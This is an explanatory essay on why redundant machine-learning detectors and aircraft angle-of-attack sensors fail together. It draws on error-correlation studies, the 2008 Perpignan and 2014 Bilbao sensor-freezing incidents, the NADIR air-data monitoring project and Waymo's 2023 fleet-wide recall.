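Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, approached the question from the perspective of insurance, where many simultaneous losses are worse than the same losses spread over time. They trained several kinds of image classifier on 2,000 colour pictures of the same sort. Networks of the same type had strongly correlated errors, but networks designed for images shared few errors with other kinds of model.

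This seems to contradict the 2021 finding that structure hardly matters, but Gottschalk and colleagues' structures differed by one layer, while Li and colleagues compared neural networks with methods as different as decision trees. Li and colleagues also didn't try to make their models accurate, and a weak model makes many mistakes on easy images that a good one gets right. Structure may therefore matter less among accurate models. They warn that many companies now start from the same public datasets and foundation models, so products from different suppliers can inherit the same flaws.

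Object detectors for driving are closer to the aircraft case. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran five different detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. The first detector made at least one error on 31.1 percent of the images, and all five still erred on 22.9 percent.

By their figures, the first two detectors erred on 31.1 and 39.5 percent of images, and both erred on 29 percent. If the errors were independent, both would have erred on only 12 percent. The correlation is about 0.74, as high as for the thumbnail pictures in 2021.

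Counting whole images understates the benefit of redundancy, because an image counts as a shared failure if every detector misses the same car, even if they found ten others. Nagao and Machida therefore also counted errors object by object. By that count, the share of errors common to all detectors fell from 19.4 percent with one detector to 4.4 percent with five. This is the best that any voting rule could achieve, since it would require always identifying which detector was right. In practice, keeping only the objects reported by at least half of the detectors gave a standard accuracy score of 0.61 with four detectors and 0.56 with five, compared with 0.59 for the best single detector.

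How often two detectors made the same mistake depended on which detectors were paired. Two versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, were both wrong on 15.6 percent of objects, compared with 7.1 percent for two detectors with different structures. Nagao and Machida also ran one detector on five cameras mounted within 60 centimetres of the centre. The common errors halved, from 19.4 to 9.7 percent, so even copies of one network share fewer errors when their pictures differ slightly. This fits the isolated errors that vanish when a few pixels change. Using several cameras would not help if a taxiway looked like a runway from every camera on the nose.

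Separate models can make the same mistakes when an image doesn't contain enough information to identify what it shows. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten kinds of model to identify land cover in an image of farmland with 204 colour bands. They trained each model five times and tested it on the same 39,191 pixels. All ten models misclassified 1,156 of these pixels in all five rounds. In one round, 83 percent of the wrong answers on the pixels that every model got wrong were the same confusion between two classes. A vote among the ten models would not have corrected these errors. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes look too similar in the recorded light, which would be the same for any model added to the ten.

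A different kind of sensor adds new information. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column below shows how often both detectors would miss the same object if their misses were independent.

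| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The correlation for all objects is about 0.4, well below the 0.74 of the two camera detectors, though the two studies count errors differently. Distance explains some of the overlap, because a distant pedestrian covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. But it isn't the only shared difficulty, because within every distance band the detectors still miss the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent. The miss rates are high partly because the labels include objects that are mostly hidden, which matter less for safety than a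 car in plain view.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a case where using different sensors does work as intended. Low sun blinds the camera, but the radar keeps measuring distances. According to the paper, this protection fails if a software fault freezes or delays the data before the system combines them.

Large models that answer questions about pictures show the same pattern. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six of them three times each on pictures of winding paths, with some randomness in every run. When two runs of a model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours 42 to 74 percent of the time. Adding randomness evidently doesn't make a model's runs fail independently. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows selected examples in which three separately trained models confidently give the same wrong answer.

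Greater accuracy may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models on text, found that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated. One would expect this if better models fail only on the hard questions.

### Two frozen probes that agreed

Ordinary sensors don't fail independently either. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. The crew was checking the leased aircraft's systems in flight because XL Airways Germany was about to return it to Air New Zealand.

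According to *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) found that workers had rinsed dust off the newly painted aircraft with water three days before the flight. The procedure required them to cover the angle-of-attack sensors, but they did not, and some water got into the casings. The aircraft was level at 32,000 feet when sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving, according to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*. The water had frozen and blocked both sensors at identical values.

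About an hour into the flight, during the approach, the crew decided to test the automatic protection against stalling by letting the aircraft slow down at only about 4,000 feet. The protection couldn't activate because it depended on the two frozen sensors. The third sensor, which still worked, triggered the stall warning close to the correct angle. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose, but the automatic trim had already moved the tail surface fully nose-up. Shortly afterwards the flight controls switched to a mode without automatic trim, and he didn't correct the trim by hand. The nose rose past 50 degrees and he lost control.

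David and Sartorius attribute the accident to several causes, including an improvised test and a crew not trained for such flights. The frozen sensors alone would not have brought the aircraft down. But two sensors had failed in the same way from the same cause, and because their readings agreed, the bad data looked good.

It happened again on 5 November 2014, on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the sequence:

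1. About eight minutes after take-off, sensors 1 and 2 froze within roughly a minute of each other, at readings of 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. Sensor 3 kept working.
2. The aircraft continued to climb and gain speed. The angle at which the stall protection acts gets smaller as speed increases, and it fell to 4.2 degrees. The computers calculated an angle of 4.5, so the aircraft appeared to be close to a stall.
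3. The co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, and the protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute.
4. About a minute later, the computers rejected unit 3 because it disagreed with the other two.

The computers had been using only units 1 and 2 for this calculation, so the correct reading had no effect even before the computers rejected it. The commander pulled his sidestick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, but he had to keep pulling to stay there. A fault message named the third sensor. The crew switched off its unit, but nothing changed, so they switched it on again. Technicians on the ground then looked at all three readings and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. Fifty-five minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off unit 2, which disabled the protection, and the controls returned to normal.

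Two such events on one family of aircraft within six years are hard to reconcile with the manufacturers' figure for two simultaneous wrong measurements, less than once in a billion flight hours. A figure like this comes from multiplying the failure rates of separate units, which leaves out shared causes such as a hose wetting both units.

### The search for a check that doesn't rely on agreement

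*A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2024) lists other causes that can affect several probes at once. Lightning can melt them, damage to the aircraft's nose can disturb the air around them, and mechanics can forget to remove the probes' covers. The same cause doesn't always produce the same signal, and the researchers think some causes may still be unknown. A monitor designed around a list of known faults could therefore miss a new one.

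Airbus, Delft University of Technology and EASA have sought better checks through the NADIR (New Air Data Monitoring) project. EASA says the project aims to detect or withstand multiple probe failures that are consistent with one another and may occur simultaneously, because current cross-checks can miss them. EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* lists a budget of 760,000 euros and a start date of November 2022. EASA scheduled a workshop for 27 May 2026 to present the final results.

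The usual approach is a residual check against instruments that don't touch the air. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is the angle between the nose and the flight path. During the 2014 descent, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon. At an assumed airspeed of about 420 knots, a descent of 4,000 feet per minute is a path about 5.5 degrees below the horizon. So the true angle of attack was roughly 2 degrees, while the frozen sensors indicated about 4.5.

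Wind complicates this calculation. At the same speed, a 10-knot updraught changes the angle of attack by about 1.4 degrees before the aircraft's path over the ground has changed much, so a monitor could flag the gust as a fault. *Enhanced Fault Detection and Diagnosis Solutions for Air Data Systems* (Goupil, 2026) therefore sets out flights during which the new monitors must raise no alarm. They include a 10-knot vertical gust, winds reconstructed from four real events, flight close to a stall, and a very long, uneventful cruise.

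Porcescu's (2026) master's thesis at Delft, *An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures*, runs three such calculations in parallel, one for each set of sensors, and takes the median. In Airbus's simulator, the method recovered the true airspeed and angle of attack even when all the physical sensors had faults, though the faults differed. Voting works here because each calculation also uses a model of the aircraft's motion.

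### What an engineer can do about a shared cause

In both incidents the third sensor was right. The technicians in 2014 could find the fault because one of the three readings differed from the others. If three copies of a network all mark the taxiway, comparing their outputs won't reveal the mistake.

Once investigators know a physical cause, they can also remove it. Mechanics can cover the sensors before they wash an aircraft, and inspectors can check that they did. Mechanics can also dry a vane that has water in it or replace it with a dry one. Replacing a computer doesn't remove an error its network has learned, because the new computer runs the same network.

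The contrast is weaker where nobody finds the cause. The manufacturer examined all three sensors from the 2014 flight in the presence of German investigators, and they found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. Even so, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) orders airlines to replace certain makes of sensor, which it says appear more vulnerable to bad weather than a newer one. It allows one of the older makes to stay in the standby position, so some aircraft could carry two designs that may not freeze in the same conditions.

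The equivalent for a network would be replacing it with one from another supplier. The measurements on detectors suggest that this helps less than a maker would hope, because most of the images that were hard for the old network are also hard for the new one. A lidar, or a GPS receiver with a runway survey, is a better candidate for an independent check.

### The same error in every vehicle

The water in the sensors at Perpignan affected only one aircraft, whereas a flaw in a network is present in every vehicle that runs the same version. Two of those vehicles can meet the same trigger within minutes of each other.

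On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars struck the same pickup truck in Phoenix, Arizona. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck drove on after the first collision, and the second car struck the pickup a few minutes later. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says the system "incorrectly predicted the future motion" of the pickup because of its unusual angle to the tow truck. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), which the US road safety regulator published, describes the defect in the same way. So the error was in prediction, the step after perception, and neither account suggests that the cars failed to detect the pickup. The case shows how software repeats an error across a fleet, but it isn't evidence about perception.

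On the recall form, a company states what share of the recalled units has the defect. For a mechanical part, the share may be a few percent, because only some parts came from a bad batch. Waymo entered 100 percent for its recall of 444 units.

A shared flaw changes how errors cluster, but doesn't by itself raise the average number of errors per trip. If 1,000 aircraft have worn vanes, the vanes fail on different days in different places. But if those aircraft share a network and an airport repaints a taxiway in a way the network misreads, every one that lands there is at risk until somebody notices. Fog over a region could affect dozens of them in the same hour, when air traffic controllers are least able to fit in aircraft that abandon a landing.

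On the other hand, errors appear sooner in a fleet. Suppose a flaw causes an error once in 100,000 landings, and each of the 1,000 aircraft lands four times a day. The error will occur about every 25 days across the fleet, while a single aircraft would take about 68 years to produce it. The maker has to recognise the error when it occurs, which is easy after a collision but hard if the crew corrected the aircraft's path.

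Software errors can also be faster to repair. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and had updated every affected vehicle by 12 January 2024, a month after they happened. EASA's directive gave airlines between seven and 22 months to replace their angle-of-attack sensors, because somebody had to make the parts and fit them to each aircraft.

The same speed is dangerous if an update makes perception worse in some conditions. If retraining fixes failures in low sun but causes new ones on wet snow, every aircraft will start making the new errors in the same few weeks, even though the average error rate may have improved.

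Makers can guard against this by running the new version on all their old test images, including every known failure, and by updating a few aircraft first. A small trial catches only common errors. Ten aircraft making 1,200 landings in a month have about a 1 percent chance of encountering a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 landings. A maker could also update just one of the three units on each aircraft. The two old units would outvote the updated one if it made a new error, but they would also outvote it when it was right about something they still get wrong.
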